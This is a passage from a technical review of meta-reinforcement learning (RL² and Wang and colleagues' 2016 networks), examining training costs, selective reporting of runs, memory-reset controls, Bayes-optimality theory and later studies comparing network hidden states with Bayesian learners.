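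The team also trained a GRU, the type of plain recurrent network that Duan and colleagues had used, with the same total size as AdA's transformer. It adapted far less well, and the team concluded that such networks cannot adapt in these worlds. Letting the GRU attend to its own stored past activations removed most of the difference. This agrees with SNAIL's results in the mazes and suggests that relying on the hidden state alone seriously limits an agent that must recall details from a long stretch of visual experience.

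Later work gave agents a longer memory and tested them in whole houses. In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to find objects in simulated homes. In a new home, the agent can draw on 64,000 steps of experience, compared with at most 500 in a two-episode trial in the small mazes, and it did better there than several other meta-reinforcement learning methods. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) notes that the agent's starting points and goals change between episodes while the home stays the same. Remembering one route would therefore help little, so the agent benefits from learning the layout. In the I-maze, by contrast, the network knew the layout from training and had to discover the goal.

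By 2026, an agent no longer needed outer training on navigation tasks to benefit from earlier visits. In *NavHarness*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose AI models navigate houses using stored maps, records of earlier tasks and notes about the house. The models check these against what they see and record corrections. On GOAT-Bench, a test of navigation to successive goals, the method raised the success rate by 18.6 percentage points for Astra and 22.6 for Opus 5, compared with separate sessions without these records. As in the 2016 experiments, performance improves with experience while the weights stay fixed. But the memory now consists largely of explicit records that persist between sessions, and Zhao and colleagues designed the procedure for using them instead of having the agent learn it through outer training.

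## Training cost, choice of runs and control runs

The ten experiments differ in how many tasks the networks trained on, what the researchers compared them with, and which networks' results they reported. The first three rows of the table describe experiments by Duan and colleagues. The rest describe experiments by Wang and colleagues, who took the I-maze from Mirowski and colleagues.

| Experiment | Tasks in training | Steps per trial | Compared with | Networks reported |
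|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, 5 to 50 arms | Unlimited | 10, 100 or 500 | Gittins, UCB1, Thompson sampling, others | Not stated |
| Random decision processes | Unlimited | 100 to 1,000 | PSRL, OPSRL, UCRL2, BEB, others | Not stated |
| Random mazes | 1,000 | Up to 500 | No other method | Best run |
| Two independent arms | Unlimited | 100 | Gittins, UCB, Thompson sampling | Best 5 of 100 |
| Two linked arms | 2 or unlimited | 100 | Gittins, UCB, Thompson sampling | Best 5 of 100 |
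| Arm that reveals the best arm | 10 | 5 | UCB, Thompson sampling | Probably best 5 of 100 |
| Changing payout rates | Unlimited | 100 or 150 | UCB, Thompson sampling, Rescorla-Wagner | Probably best 5 of 100 |
| Two-step task | 2 | 20 | Predicted choice patterns | Unclear |
| Harlow's task | About a million | Up to 3,600 | No other method | All 100 runs of the best settings |
| I-maze | 4 | Fixed time | Network without memory | Best 5 settings |

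The experiments with images do not compare the networks with a competing algorithm. They can show that a network improves within a trial, but only the experiments with bandits and random decision processes measure how well a network learns against an outside standard.

### The price of fast learning

For bandits, Duan and colleagues list up to 1,000 updates with a batch size of 250,000. The batch size almost certainly counts steps, not trials. They used the reinforcement learning library rllab, and elsewhere in the thesis Duan labels the corresponding number "Sim. steps per Iter." If it counted trials, training one network on 500-pull bandits would have taken up to 125 billion pulls.

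The table shows the outer training for one network. The figures in the first four rows are upper limits.

| Experiment | Steps | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits, 10 pulls | 250 million | 25 million |
| Bandits, 500 pulls | 250 million | 500,000 |
| Random decision processes | 2.5 billion | 2.5 to 25 million |
| Random mazes | 250 million | 500,000 or more |
| Two independent arms | 2 million | 20,000 |
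| Harlow's task | At least 640 million | 3.2 million |

Training may have stopped earlier. The learning curves for bandits end at about 300 updates (75 million steps) for trials of 10 pulls and about 600 updates (150 million steps) for longer trials. The curves for the decision processes reach at least 5,000 updates (1.25 billion steps).

Each of Wang and colleagues' bandit networks took far less training, partly because it had only two arms to deal with. But the published curves come from a search over 100 networks, which took 200 million pulls in total. All of those pulls count as training if the search is needed to find a good network.

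A network that reaches the goal quickly in a new maze has already trained for a very long time in other mazes. In the small mazes, the trained network takes about 285 fewer steps over two episodes than random play. At that rate, it would need nearly 900,000 new mazes to save as many steps as the 250 million used in training. It would need even more if the comparison were with a competent hand-written explorer.

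On bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² earns 1.1 more reward per trial than tuned UCB1, while random play earns 32.5 less. Suppose the network trained on real bandits and played no better than chance during the first four updates, which cover 10,000 bandits. It would earn 325,000 less than UCB1 over those updates and need about 295,000 later bandits to make up the difference.

In a simulator, rewards lost during training don't matter, and training takes only computing time. Outer training makes most sense when simulated practice takes little computation, mistakes on the real task have serious consequences, and the same network will face many tasks. It is also more useful when there is no good algorithm for the task distribution. Good algorithms exist for bandits with independent arms, so the network has little to gain there. On the bandit with a revealing arm, the network earned 9.55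 more per trial than Thompson sampling, so it would make up for a similar amount of reward lost in training much sooner.

### What the hand-designed algorithms got for free

Thompson sampling and the Gittins index need no outer training, but Duan and colleagues gave them the true distribution of payout rates. The network had to learn what it needed about that distribution from sampled bandits. This makes its results more impressive, but knowing the distribution is less of an advantage than it may seem, because someone without it could estimate it from past bandits. If payout rates are uniformly distributed, a thousand arms with well-known rates are enough to estimate the average rate to within about 0.01. Estimating a distribution becomes hard when tasks vary in ways that are difficult to write down, as mazes do.

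Tuning gave the other algorithms a small amount of outer training too. Duan and colleagues tried 11 constants for UCB1 in each setting. If they tested each constant on 1,000 bandits, tuning for trials of 100 pulls took 1.1 million pulls, less than half a per cent of the network's limit.

The paper doesn't say whether the constants were tuned on the same bandits used for the published averages. If they were, the winning constant's score would be partly due to luck, which would slightly favour the rival algorithms. The same applies to the Gittins index, for which the paper reports the best of several approximations.

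### Which networks the papers report

For their bandits with independent and linked arms, Wang and colleagues trained networks with 100 random combinations of learning rate and discount factor. They ranked the networks on 150 test bandits and plotted the average of the best five on another 150. A network can rank high by being lucky with its test bandits, so using new bandits makes the curves a fair measure of how those five networks play.

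The curves are a poor guide to the result of a single training run. If the average regret of the 100 networks followed a normal distribution, the best five would lie about two standard deviations below the mean. Each combination of settings apparently had only one run, so some of the five may also have ranked highly because of favourable starting weights. The curves support the claim that this method can produce a network that beats Thompson sampling, but they do not show how often it does.

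Selecting the best runs also probably makes the successful transfers between bandit distributions look better than a user should expect. Wang and colleagues chose the best five networks separately for each "agent-task configuration", which seems to mean each pair of training and test distributions. If so, networks trained on easy bandits and tested on hard ones were selected for doing well on the hard ones. A user who doesn't know the test distribution in advance couldn't make that choice. The relatively poor transfer from hard bandits is more convincing, because it appeared even in the five best networks.

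The paper's table of settings gives one learning rate and one discount factor for the experiments with the revealing arm and the changing payout rates. If the rule of five in 100 also applied to these experiments, the 100 networks may have differed only in their random starting points.

Wang and colleagues are most open about Harlow's task, where they show the final performance of all 100 runs with the best settings. Two stacked LSTMs succeeded in 43 per cent of runs and a single LSTM in 26 per cent. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so the second LSTM probably helped. The accompanying learning curve is less informative because it averages the best 40 runs, and with 43 successful runs that average is bound to end at the highest possible score.

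For the mazes, Duan and colleagues report only the best run, without saying how many runs there were or how they chose it. If they chose it by its score on the test mazes, chance would inflate the result only slightly, since the average path length over 1,000 mazes is uncertain by only about one step in small mazes. A larger problem is that the best run probably earned the most reward partly because it remembered the goal, so other runs may have shortened their paths less on the second attempt at a maze. For bandits and decision processes, the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

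### Withholding the reward

Wang and colleagues repeated their bandit and two-step experiments without the reward as an input. Performance fell to chance, even on the easiest linked bandit.

This outcome was inevitable if the experiments worked as intended. Without the reward, a bandit network receives only its own past actions and the step number, and neither contains any information about which arm is better. In the two-step task it also receives the states, but these depend on its actions and on fixed transition probabilities, not on which state is more rewarding. The control still checks that the task doesn't reveal the answer through some other input, and it confirms that the networks' success depends on the rewards they received during the trial.

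However, this control is weak evidence of how much of the past the networks use, because a network that used only the last reward would also fall to chance without that input.

### Resetting the memory

Duan tested this in the thesis with two more networks. The "resetting network" trains like RL² but clears its hidden state after every episode, in both training and testing. The "single-episode network" trains on one-episode trials, then plays several episodes in a row, keeping its hidden state between them. Their average total rewards on bandits were as follows:

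| Pulls | Arms | Random | Single-episode | Resetting | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 50.4 | 68.7 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 48.4 | 72.7 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 78.0 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 251.9 | 340.6 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 249.2 | 371.0 | 432.5 |
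| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 248.5 | 384.1 | 438.9 |

An episode here is a single pull. The single-episode network never had a second pull in training, so it could not learn to use the result of the first, and it plays at random.

The resetting network does surprisingly well. Clearing the hidden state doesn't remove the last action and the last reward, which arrive as new inputs. As Duan explains, the network can pull the same arm again if it has just paid 1. Suppose it always does so and moves to another arm after a 0. It then stays on an arm with payout rate $p_i$ for $1/(1-p_i)$ pulls on average, and in a long trial with $K$ arms the share of pulls that pay 1 is

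$$1-\frac{K}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1-p_i}}.$$

With two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, this rule averages 0.69 per pull, compared with 0.55 for random play. When the reward probabilities are drawn uniformly, it averages about 0.69 with 5 arms and 0.74 with 10. The resetting network averaged 0.68 and 0.74 over 500 pulls, so it very probably learned this rule or something close to it.

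The resetting network is a useful baseline for the short trials. With 10 arms and 10 pulls, it achieves 94 per cent of RL²'s gain over random play, so a longer memory adds almost nothing. It also beats Thompson sampling in four of the nine settings, including the one with 50 arms and 100 pulls (78.0 against 64.5). With 5 arms and 500 pulls, its share of RL²'s gain drops to 60 per cent. The longer trials are therefore much better evidence that RL² accumulates information over many pulls.

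In the random decision processes, an episode has 10 steps. The table gives the average reward per episode.

| Episodes | Random | Single-episode | Resetting | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 15.6 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.9 | 18.7 |
| 75 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 19.1 |

The single-episode network earns about 1 point, almost exactly what an agent can gain by learning within one episode. It keeps its hidden state between episodes but does not benefit from it, however long the trial is. Memory across episodes helps only if the network has learned to use it during outer training.

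The resetting network earns 2 to 3 points more than random play, which is more than it could gain by learning within a single episode. Some information must therefore have survived the reset, most likely through the last action. Every episode starts in the same state, so a network could end each episode with whichever action had worked best at the start, then read that action from its input when the next episode begins. An agent that always knew the best action for the start state, but had to relearn everything else, would earn about 13 points per episode. Duan mentions the one-step memory but doesn't examine how the network used it. Even with this information, the resetting network earns 6 points less than RL² in the longest trials.

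In the mazes, the average number of steps on successful runs was as follows.

| Maze | Episode | Single-episode | Resetting | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 49.4 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Small | 2 | 51.1 | 47.0 | 39.1 |
| Small | 5 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 43.9 |
| Large | 1 | 190.4 | 189.8 | 180.1 |
| Large | 2 | 191.4 | 172.2 | 151.8 |
| Large | 5 | 191.5 | 175.6 | 169.3 |

In small mazes, all three networks search about equally well in the first episode, but only RL² becomes much faster in the second. This is the best evidence in the maze experiment that the hidden state carries useful information from one episode to the next. The evidence is weaker in large mazes, where the resetting network takes 18 fewer steps in the second episode than in the first, and RL² takes 28 fewer. Each RL² average is uncertain by about 6 steps. By the fifth episode, the two networks differ by only 6 steps.

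The share of "improved" mazes counts ties as improvements, so a network can score highly without finding shorter paths. In small mazes, the share was 91.7 per cent for RL², 85.0 per cent for the resetting network and 82.9 per cent for the single-episode network, whose paths didn't get shorter on average. In large mazes, the shares were 71.4, 69.3 and 63.3 per cent, in the same order. If a network behaves the same way in both episodes, its second path is as likely to be longer as shorter, so the score of 82.9 per cent implies ties in about two thirds of the small mazes.

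### Reproductions and reviews

Two studies by other groups roughly reproduce parts of the results. Bhatia and colleagues trained a transformer version of RL² on the same random decision processes, and it earned about as much as the 2016 networks over 10 and 50 episodes. Kveton and colleagues trained recurrent networks on bandits with two uniform arms and found, as Wang and colleagues had, that the network ranked between Thompson sampling and Gittins. Each study changed the training or the network, so they support the general findings but not the exact figures.

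The maze results have less independent support. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) also studied RL² and mazes, but four of its eight authors had worked on the original RL² paper.

Public implementations make the method easier to repeat, though not necessarily the 2016 experiments. One is in garage, a reinforcement learning library. According to garage's documentation page *RL2*, the original code joined all episodes of a trial into one long episode before calculating returns, which is how an action in the first episode gets credit for reward in the second.

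The examples in garage use simulated robots, including a runner called half-cheetah. Duan tested RL² on similar tasks, such as running at an unknown target speed. RL² performed well from the first attempt, whereas the gradient-based MAML could need 40 or more. Duan considered these tasks somewhat simplistic because the reward reveals the task after a single step. Good results on them are therefore no substitute for repeating the bandit or maze experiments, where the agent has to explore.

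Duan and colleagues submitted their paper to ICLR 2017, a machine learning conference, and the circulating version still has the header "Under review". It leaves out the two control networks and the exact optimum for 10-pull bandits. All of these first appear in Duan's thesis a year later.

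## What later work found inside networks trained this way

Both 2016 papers describe the trained network's activity as a learning algorithm in its own right, but they measured only behaviour (reward, regret, choice patterns and path lengths). Duan's control runs later confirmed that the networks depend on their memory, but did not examine what the memory contains.

"Learning algorithm" can mean three things here. The weakest claim is that the network collects about as much reward as a good learner would. A stronger claim is that its hidden state contains the information a good learner needs, which in a bandit is how many ones and zeros each arm has produced. The strongest claim is that each new result changes the hidden state just as it would change a Bayesian learner's beliefs.

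A network can play well and store the right information without updating it as a Bayesian learner would. For example, its hidden state could list every pull and payout in order. The counts of wins and losses for each arm can be worked out from that list. But a win followed by a loss on the same arm gives a different list from a loss followed by a win, while a Bayesian learner ends up with the same beliefs either way.

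### Why full optimisation leads to Bayes-optimal play

Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, several of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, set out the theory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). They argue that a network that fully optimises the outer training objective must follow a Bayes-optimal policy, meaning one that earns the most reward on average for an agent that knows only the task distribution.

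The argument is easiest to follow for prediction. Suppose a network watches the payouts $x_1,x_2,\dots$ of one arm and has to give a probability for the next payout. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Over many tasks $M$, the lowest average penalty goes to

$$\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_M p(x_t\mid M)\,p(M\mid x_{<t}),$$

which is the Bayesian prediction. The network never has to compute the posterior $p(M\mid x_{<t})$, because the sampling of tasks does that work. If payout rates are uniform, good arms are overrepresented among the training trials that begin with a 1, in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives, and two thirds of those trials continue with another 1. A network that learns this frequency gives the Bayesian answer.

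The same holds for actions. Across all training trials that share a given history, the average reward that follows an action is an average over the tasks that could have produced that history, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A network whose weights maximise total reward must pick the action with the highest average after every history that occurs, and dynamic programming would pick the same one.

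The training signal matters, however. If the network learns to predict the actions of an expert who already knows the task, the lowest penalty goes to a different policy:

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_M p(M\mid h)\,\pi^*_M(a),$$

where $h$ is the history and $\pi^*_M$ the expert's policy in task $M$. This is Thompson sampling. With two uniform arms, the imitator would therefore stay with an arm after a first success only two thirds of the time, while a network trained on reward should always stay.

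The conclusion holds only if the network has enough capacity to represent the Bayes-optimal policy, outer training finds the optimum, and the test tasks come from the training distribution. In Duan and colleagues' bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, their imitation test suggests that the network had enough capacity, but training did not find the optimum, since RL² had almost twice the regret of the Gittins index. The theory describes the policy that successful training would produce, so it gives little information about how close a particular network has come to it.

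Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that a Bayes-optimal agent considers only the expected reward. It is indifferent between a certain reward of 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1, and it treats a situation it knows nothing about like any other gamble. The researchers obtained networks that sought out risk by changing how the training experience was generated, for example by adding a second agent that anticipated the learner's plans and helped them succeed. Memory and outer training therefore produce a Bayes-optimal agent only if the training experience comes from ordinary tasks, which do not respond to the agent's plans.

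Even when all the conditions hold, the argument leaves much about the inside of the network unspecified. The hidden state must contain a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything the agent needs. Ortega and colleagues note that this statistic need not be minimal, so it may also contain information the agent does not need. The summary needed for acting can be smaller than the posterior. In the bandit whose two rates add up to 1, one running count is enough for optimal play, although it does not show how many pulls the evidence is based on.

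### Comparing two learners as state machines

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), a group that overlaps with Ortega's, tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained ten LSTM networks on each of 14 tasks for which good Bayesian solutions can be computed. In ten tasks the network predicted coin flips, categories or continuous quantities, and the other four were two-armed bandits. Every trial had 20 steps, and the bandit rewards had a discount factor of 0.95.

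The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian learners. For the prediction tasks, the researchers compared the two sets of probabilities directly. For the bandits, they compared average reward because several policies can be equally good, so the networks may have matched the Bayesian learners' reward while making different choices. The ten networks for each task differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

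This result is better than that of the 2016 networks, which did slightly worse than Gittins with two independent arms. Mikulik and colleagues used shorter trials. They also trained each bandit network for 100 million steps, compared with 2 million in 2016, and so came closer to the full optimisation that the theory requires.

Their Bayesian bandit player used Gittins indices, which are not exactly optimal when the number of pulls is fixed. With two arms that pay 0 or 1 and only 20 pulls, the player can face 8,855 different combinations of win and loss counts when choosing an arm, so it would have been easy to compute the optimal strategy exactly with dynamic programming. The difference in reward between the two strategies is probably small.

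To look inside, Mikulik and colleagues treated both learners as state machines. A recurrent network with fixed weights is one: an input $x$ and a state $s$ determine the output $f(x,s)$ and the next state $g(x,s)$. The Bayesian learner is another, with the counts as its state. Machine A simulates machine B if there is a translation $\phi$ from B's states to A's states such that

$$\phi\big(g_B(x,s)\big)=g_A\big(x,\phi(s)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad f_B(x,s)=f_A\big(x,\phi(s)\big).$$

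The first equation requires that updating a state and then translating it give the same result as translating it and then updating it. The second requires equal outputs. If each machine simulates the other, they do the same computation in different notation.

Real networks can only satisfy this approximately, so the researchers measured how far they fell short. They ran both learners on the same histories and reduced the network's state (512 numbers for the bandits) to the directions in which it varied most, keeping as many directions as there are numbers in the Bayesian state. They then trained a second network to translate between the two sets of states. On new trials, they measured the error in the translated states and how much the outputs differed after translation.

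Translating the network's states into Bayesian ones worked well, with small errors in both states and outputs. The reverse translation worked less well, and the outputs afterward sometimes differed noticeably.

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this happened because the networks keep unnecessary distinctions, which nothing in training penalises. For example, the Bayesian learner is in the same state after the coin flips heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because both contain two heads and one tail. If the network is in a different state after each sequence, a translator can map both network states to the one Bayesian state, but it cannot map that state back to both. If the networks had instead lost information that the Bayesian learner keeps, translation into Bayesian states would have been worse.

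The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Computational equivalence requires a good translation in both directions. The networks' behaviour and the one direction that worked support only the claim that the hidden state contains the relevant statistics.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested the condition on capacity by replacing the LSTM with networks that saw only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows severely reduced performance. When the window covered the whole trial, performance recovered almost completely on some tasks but levelled off below the LSTM's on others.

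### Why even untrained networks pass part of the test

The researchers themselves report a further weakness in the bandit evidence. The states of an untrained network with random weights could already be translated into Bayesian ones with little error, and training often made no significant difference to that error.

They attribute this to a reservoir effect. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to send each history to its own hidden state, so the state identifies the history. A flexible translator can then learn to compute the counts from that state, even if the network hasn't computed them itself. In this direction, a small error in the translated states is therefore weak evidence about what outer training has taught the network.

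The output comparison tests whether the network and the Bayesian learner earn the same reward after translation. It does separate trained from untrained networks, but in bandits it mostly repeats the behavioural finding, because a trained network and a Bayesian learner both play well and small errors in the translated counts rarely reduce reward much. Most of the specifically structural evidence for bandits therefore has to come from translating Bayesian states into the network's states, where the match was poorer.

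The same caution applies to studies that only decode beliefs from hidden states. Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it or that training put it there in a convenient form.

### Training the memory to predict

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the state-machine test to more tasks, comparing a version of RL² with an agent whose memory learns differently. Predictive coding is a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next.

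In the standard agent, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units, which feeds the part that chooses actions. Training on reward adjusts all the weights. The other agent has the same layers, but its recurrent and narrow layers learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and training on reward adjusts only the part that chooses actions. A penalty also discourages the narrow layer from changing its summary more than the new evidence warrants.

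On bandits with two uniform arms and 40 pulls, both agents earned close to the Bayes-optimal reward. Their average errors in translated states, multiplied by 100, were as follows.

| Layer | Direction of translation | Standard agent | Predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Network to Bayesian | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Narrow | Bayesian to network | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Recurrent | Network to Bayesian | 1.2 | 0.7 |
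| Recurrent | Bayesian to network | 11.4 | 21.4 |

A largely separate group repeated the earlier finding in the standard agent's recurrent layer. The counts are easy to recover from the hidden state, but they do not fully determine it. The hidden state's units range from −1 to 1, so an average squared error of 0.114 in predicting them from the counts means that at least 11 per cent of their variation is unrelated to the counts, unless the translator fitted badly.

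Prediction made the narrow layer much more like a Bayesian belief. The result was mixed in the recurrent layer, where the counts were somewhat easier to recover from the predictive agent's states than from the standard agent's, but translating the counts into those states worked much less well. Since the recurrent layer carries information from step to step, the predictive agent's memory still holds far more than the minimum, but the agent gained a compact summary of that memory for choosing actions.

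The penalty contributed to this, since without it the error in translating the narrow layer into Bayesian states rose from 1.8 to 4.2. Letting reward training also shape the memory made little difference in most tasks, which suggests that the prediction objective was mainly responsible for the result.

An agent with a less tidy memory did not necessarily play worse. Both agents did well on bandits with changing payout rates and on most versions of the Tiger task, in which the agent can give up some reward for unreliable hints about which of two doors hides a tiger. In the hardest version, where the hints were right 70 per cent of the time and the tiger sometimes moved, only the predictive agent came close to the optimum.

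The difference was largest on a bandit modelled on Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed task, in which one arm reveals which of the other ten is best. The standard agent learned to pull the revealing arm first but did not use that information consistently. The predictive agent learned the optimal strategy. The error in translating Bayesian states into states of the narrow layer was 2.3 for the predictive agent and 51.3 for the standard agent.

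This does not contradict the success of 2016. Wang and colleagues gave each possible reward its own input signal, whereas Kuo and colleagues' network received a plain number and had to learn that 0.3 stands for arm 3. Kuo and colleagues also used a simple recurrent network without gates, so their standard agent may be weaker than an LSTM. They suggest that inadequate representation contributed to the poor play. That is plausible, because predicting rewards directly trains the network to interpret the revealing arm's payout. But an agent that has not learned to use this information also gets little training to store it, so the poor play could also have caused the poor representation.

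### Posterior sampling in transformers

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen and colleagues, October 2026) addresses a similar question about transformers. Its models performed about as well as Thompson sampling in some settings, but their action probabilities changed when the researchers altered a history while keeping its sufficient statistic the same.

These transformers learned only by supervised prediction, whereas the 2016 networks learned from the reward their own actions earned. Two were trained to name the best arm, and one to continue recorded play by Thompson sampling. By Ortega and colleagues' argument, perfect training of this kind leads to Thompson sampling, and the 2016 training leads to the Bayes-optimal policy.

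Chen and colleagues also tested a property that Thompson sampling must have. If a model continues a history by generating its own actions and payouts, its probability of choosing an arm may rise or fall, but on average it should stay the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a\mid h_{t+m})\mid h_t\big]=\pi(a\mid h_t).$$

Probabilities that behave like this form a martingale. In the earlier choice between an arm with a known payout rate of 0.55 and one with a uniform unknown rate, Thompson sampling chooses the unknown arm with probability 0.45. Pulling that arm raises the probability to about 0.70 after a success and lowers it to about 0.20 after a failure. Both results are equally likely, so the average is still 0.45.

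The model that continued Thompson sampling's play failed this test in all but two settings. Its action probabilities also differed from Thompson sampling's on the same recorded histories, even where the two had about the same regret.

A second model, which predicted the best arm together with that arm's reward, failed every time, but this is less informative because even a perfectly trained model of this kind would probably fail. It learned the reward an arm gives when it is the best one, which is higher than the arm's average reward (2/3 rather than 1/2 with two uniform arms). Treating these predictions as ordinary pulls therefore produces histories that are too favourable.

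The martingale test does not apply to the 2016 networks, because a Bayes-optimal player would fail it too. In the example, that player always chooses the unknown arm when two pulls are left. On the last pull, it chooses that arm again only if the previous pull succeeded, which happens half the time. Its average probability of choosing the unknown arm falls from 1 to 0.5 because it no longer has a reason to explore.

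The test with altered histories does carry over. A Bayes-optimal bandit player needs only the counts and the number of pulls left, so reordering past results should not change the value of its actions. Running this test on a recurrent network trained on reward would show whether the unnecessary distinctions in its hidden state also affect its choices. Mikulik and colleagues' comparison of average rewards could easily miss such an effect.

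However, a network could fail the reordering test and still be nearly Bayes-optimal in normal play. Chen and colleagues reordered histories by sorting payouts from lowest to highest. With payouts of 0 and 1, this puts every failure before every success, which hardly ever happens in hundreds of real pulls. Training only rewards good behaviour after histories that actually occur, so the network could react oddly to a sorted one. Swapping a few neighbouring results would be a fairer test of the strategy the network normally uses.

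### Reading an algorithm from the weights

All these studies compare a network's behavior or internal states with those of a known learner. A more direct approach is to work out what the weights compute, as Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) do for a simple case in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They find it unsurprising that a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm behaves like one. They find it more puzzling when ordinary reinforcement learning produces the same effect, and count both 2016 papers as examples.

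They studied a simplified transformer that estimates how much reward will follow from each state under a fixed policy. With certain weights, each layer performs one round of temporal-difference learning, a standard method that moves the estimate for a state towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With $\phi_i$ as a list of numbers describing state $i$, $\phi_i'$ as the expected description of the state after it and $R_i$ as the reward, layer $l$ changes the implicit estimate $w_l$ to

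$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\sum_i\big(R_i+\gamma\,w_l^\top\phi_i'-w_l^\top\phi_i\big)\,\phi_i.$$

Earlier work had found that training arrives at these weights. The 2025 paper proves that they are among the best possible weights for the training objective, and that the estimates approach the true values as the number of layers grows.

One can read this algorithm line by line in the weights, which nobody has made possible for the 2016 networks. But the setting leaves out most of what made those networks interesting. The transformer does not choose actions, so it never has to explore. In the version with the proofs, its input also contains the reward and transition probabilities of every state, so it has nothing to infer about the task, no posterior to track, and only a calculation to do.

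## A general learning method, or recognition of a familiar kind of task?

A full account of how a network updates its hidden state would not show how far its learning extends beyond the tasks it trained on. In the 2016 experiments, outer training may have produced a reinforcement learning algorithm that can improve at new tasks in general. Alternatively, the weights may store which tasks exist and how to act in each, while the hidden state is used only to identify the current task. Both interpretations can predict exactly the same behaviour within the training distribution.

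### From two possible tasks to a continuum

Wang and colleagues' easy linked bandit contains only two tasks. Either the left arm pays out with probability 0.9 and the right arm with probability 0.1, or the reverse. After one win, the arm the agent pulled is the better one with probability 0.9, and after two wins on the same arm, with probability 0.99. The agent therefore seems to be recognizing which of the two tasks it faces.

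No two of Duan and colleagues' random decision processes are alike, so a network cannot solve new ones simply by memorising those it was trained on. Mishra and colleagues conclude that it must learn an algorithm for solving them.

However, a Bayes-optimal player infers the task in both cases. The cases differ in how many tasks the posterior has to cover. The table compares three Bayesian learners that predict an arm's next payout. They differ only in which payout rates they consider possible, and each initially treats its possible rates as equally likely.

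| Possible payout rates | Prediction after 3 ones and 1 zero | Prediction after 52 ones and 48 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Any rate from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

All three apply Bayes' rule to the same results. The first chooses between two familiar arms. The third seems to learn the arm's average from scratch, but considering only five possible rates gives nearly the same prediction after four pulls. Recognition and learning are therefore two ends of a scale, and the task distribution determines where on that scale a good learner must be.

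The last column shows why the position on the scale matters. An arm that gives a reward on 52 of 100 pulls probably has a rate near 0.5. The first learner assigns zero probability to such rates, so more pulls won't correct its estimate. It settles on 0.9 instead, because a result with four more rewarded pulls than unrewarded ones is 6,561 times as likely at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.1.

A trained network won't necessarily fail in the same way. Outer training shapes only its responses to histories that occur in training, so its behaviour on an unfamiliar task could be sensible or absurd, and only tests on such tasks can show which.

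### Robots whose first reward gives the task away

The clearest case of recognition comes from simulated robots. In the running tasks where Duan found that RL² adapts much faster than the gradient-based MAML, a single reward is enough to identify the task.

Mishra and colleagues made a similar comparison with two robots, a cheetah that moves in a plane and a four-legged ant. Each had to run either in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed. For the cheetah, the direction could only be forward or backward, so there were just two tasks. In the speed tasks, the reward at each step was

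$$r=-|v-g|,$$

where $v$ is the robot's forward speed, which it can observe, and $g$ is the target. Suppose targets are never negative. A robot that starts at rest and gets a reward of −1.3 then knows that the target is 1.3. If it is already running at 1.5 and gets −0.8, the target could be 0.7 or 2.3, but a slight change of speed will settle the matter.

For one gradient step, MAML used 20 episodes of 200 steps (4,000 steps) with the cheetah and 40 episodes (8,000 steps) with the ant. Two episodes were enough for the recurrent network and for SNAIL, and more episodes did not improve their performance. Both identified the task within the first few steps and then ran about as well as a policy trained for that task alone. Mishra and colleagues describe the best strategy here as closer to identifying the task than to a true reinforcement learning algorithm.

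These tests can't show whether the networks can also learn more generally, because the tasks don't require it. The networks had already learned the difficult part, running, in outer training.

RL²'s lead over MAML does not depend on such obvious clues, though. A single payout from a bandit reveals little, and RL² still led when trials had 100 pulls:

| Arms | Random | MAML | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
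| 5 | 49.9 | 67.1 | 78.7 |
| 10 | 49.9 | 70.1 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 49.8 | 70.3 | 84.9 |

MAML achieved only about 60 per cent of RL²'s gain over random play. It earned less than even Duan's resetting network, which had little information beyond the last pull and its result. MAML came within 0.2 of RL² in the 10-pull settings, but those settings test exploration only weakly.

According to Mishra and colleagues, the results on the robot tasks differ because the networks with memory can specialise in the tasks' considerable structure, whereas MAML applies a general-purpose strategy, gradient descent. If they are right, RL² is fast because outer training has fitted its inner learning to one task distribution, and that fit could hurt its performance on tasks from another distribution.

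### Target speeds outside the training range

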